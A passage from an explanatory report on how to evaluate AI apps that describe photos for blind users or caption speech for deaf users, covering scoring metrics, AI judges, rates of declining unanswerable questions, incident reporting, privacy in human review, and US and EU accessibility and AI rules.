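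| Photo guidance | Explain how to turn or move the object | Whether the instruction fits a known fault in a test photo |
| Comprehensive information | Give its best reading of all relevant details, with caveats | How many items from a checklist it mentions |
| Awareness of context | Adapt to the user's abilities and situation | Very little |
| Privacy protection | Point out private details and how to keep them out of the photo | Alerts about invented addresses in test photos |
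| Open uncertainty | State how confident it is and what limits it | Calibration on questions with known answers |
| Graceful hand-off | Suggest a better source when it lacks the knowledge | Responses to tasks it is known to fail |

Some of the behaviours conflict. A model that gives its best reading of everything will sometimes guess a dose it should decline to read. A model that states its uncertainty may receive lower ratings, as in the study by Huh and colleagues. Developers therefore need to score openness about uncertainty against the truth, and let blind users decide how the model should phrase it.

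Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also suggest training on successful conversations between blind people and apps or human assistants, with feedback from both sides. If "successful" means that the user was satisfied, the training data will include errors the user missed. Someone who can see the photos should check the conversations before training.

Traditional automatic scores, which count the words an answer shares with a reference, can reward a dangerous answer over an admission of uncertainty. If the correct answer is "These are 200 mg ibuprofen tablets", then "These are 100 mg ibuprofen tablets" shares five of its six words, while "I can't read the strength" shares none. Huh and colleagues found that such scores also ranked Gemini above both GPT-4V and the human experts, largely because they penalised longer answers. An AI judge reversed this ranking and agreed moderately well with human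 raters.

An AI judge needs better evidence than the model it is judging. *PoSh* (2025) has people compare descriptions with a correct one and grade mistakes and missing details separately. Researchers can then test automatic judges against these grades. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) instructs its judge to compare an answer with a reference, then check any difference against the image. If the image is ambiguous, the judge follows the reference. This makes sense for blind people's photos, since blur can mislead the judge too.

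### Outside tests, incident reports and human review

An outside tester can include questions that nobody could answer from the photo. These are common in real use. *BLaVe-CoT* (2025) reports that about 28% of VizWiz questions are difficult to answer, and 230 of the 600 questions in Huh and colleagues' sample were unanswerable. The next table shows how often the models and experts declined to answer, with and without an instruction to do so when necessary.

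| | Unanswerable questions declined | Declined questions that really were unanswerable | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82% | 66% | 68% |
| GPT-4V, with instruction | 88% | 60% | 68% |
| Gemini | 14% | 78% | 46% |
| Gemini, with instruction | 51% | 65% | 55% |
| Human experts | 57% | 68% | 60% |

An app that declined every question would score well on the first column, so testers need the second column as well. The experts' low score also shows a problem with the labels. Crowd workers, who often answered quickly, had decided by majority vote which questions were unanswerable, but the experts answered 99 of those 230. A model that reads a difficult photo correctly would therefore lose marks for answering. A better test would use products whose details the tester already knows, photographed at several levels of blur.

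Incident reports can reveal problems that no tester thought of, but they can't measure how often errors happen. Suppose two apps each make 100 errors. Users notice 90 of the first app's errors, which are absurd, but only ten of the second app's, which are plausible. If people report one in ten of the errors they notice, the first app gets nine reports and the second gets one. A regulator who compared the totals would start by investigating the first app, even though users miss far more of the second app's errors.

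Human review of randomly chosen answers avoids this bias but reduces users' privacy. To estimate an error rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, reviewers would need to check roughly 1,500 answers. If the photos submitted for those answers are as sensitive as those in the diary study, about 250 would show things like medical details, bank letters or faces. More than half of the blind people Garg and colleagues surveyed said they would use only AI, and not a human assistant, when privacy mattered most, a choice that routine review by strangers would take away.

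Leaving out the sensitive photos would make the error rate look too low, because many of them show letters and medicine labels, the kind of text that the diary study's app misread most often. Developers could instead ask users to donate particular photos, or send volunteers test packages and invented letters to photograph at home. Neither method samples everyday use perfectly, but a reviewer can check the answers without reading anyone's real mail.

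### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act require public bodies to communicate as effectively with disabled people as with others. Private businesses open to the public, including doctors' offices, must provide aids such as interpreters, readers or real-time captions when these are needed for effective communication, unless this would be an undue burden. Under the regulations, a qualified interpreter or reader should work effectively, accurately and impartially, and handle any specialised vocabulary. The regulations don't set a maximum error rate for people or AI.

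The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, requires television captions to be accurate, complete, in time with the sound and placed where they don't block important parts of the picture. Its rules don't set a minimum accuracy percentage, and they don't cover a captioning app on a patient's phone.

The European Accessibility Act requires providers of services that give access to television and video to transmit subtitles with adequate quality and in time with the sound. This concerns how subtitles reach the viewer more than whether the words are right. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires member states to make programmes steadily more accessible, but it doesn't set an accuracy level either. National regulators can go further, and some use the NER score for captions.

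The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their providers must declare that level and report serious incidents. An ordinary description or captioning app doesn't clearly fit any of the high-risk categories, although one sold as a medical device might.

Under these rules, if an app changes "fifteen minutes" to "fifty", a deaf patient may have grounds to argue that the clinic failed to communicate effectively, but he can't complain until he discovers the mistake. A clinic could look for such errors by having staff read common instructions aloud in a normal consulting room and counting the wrong numbers, wrong drug names and missing negatives in the captions.
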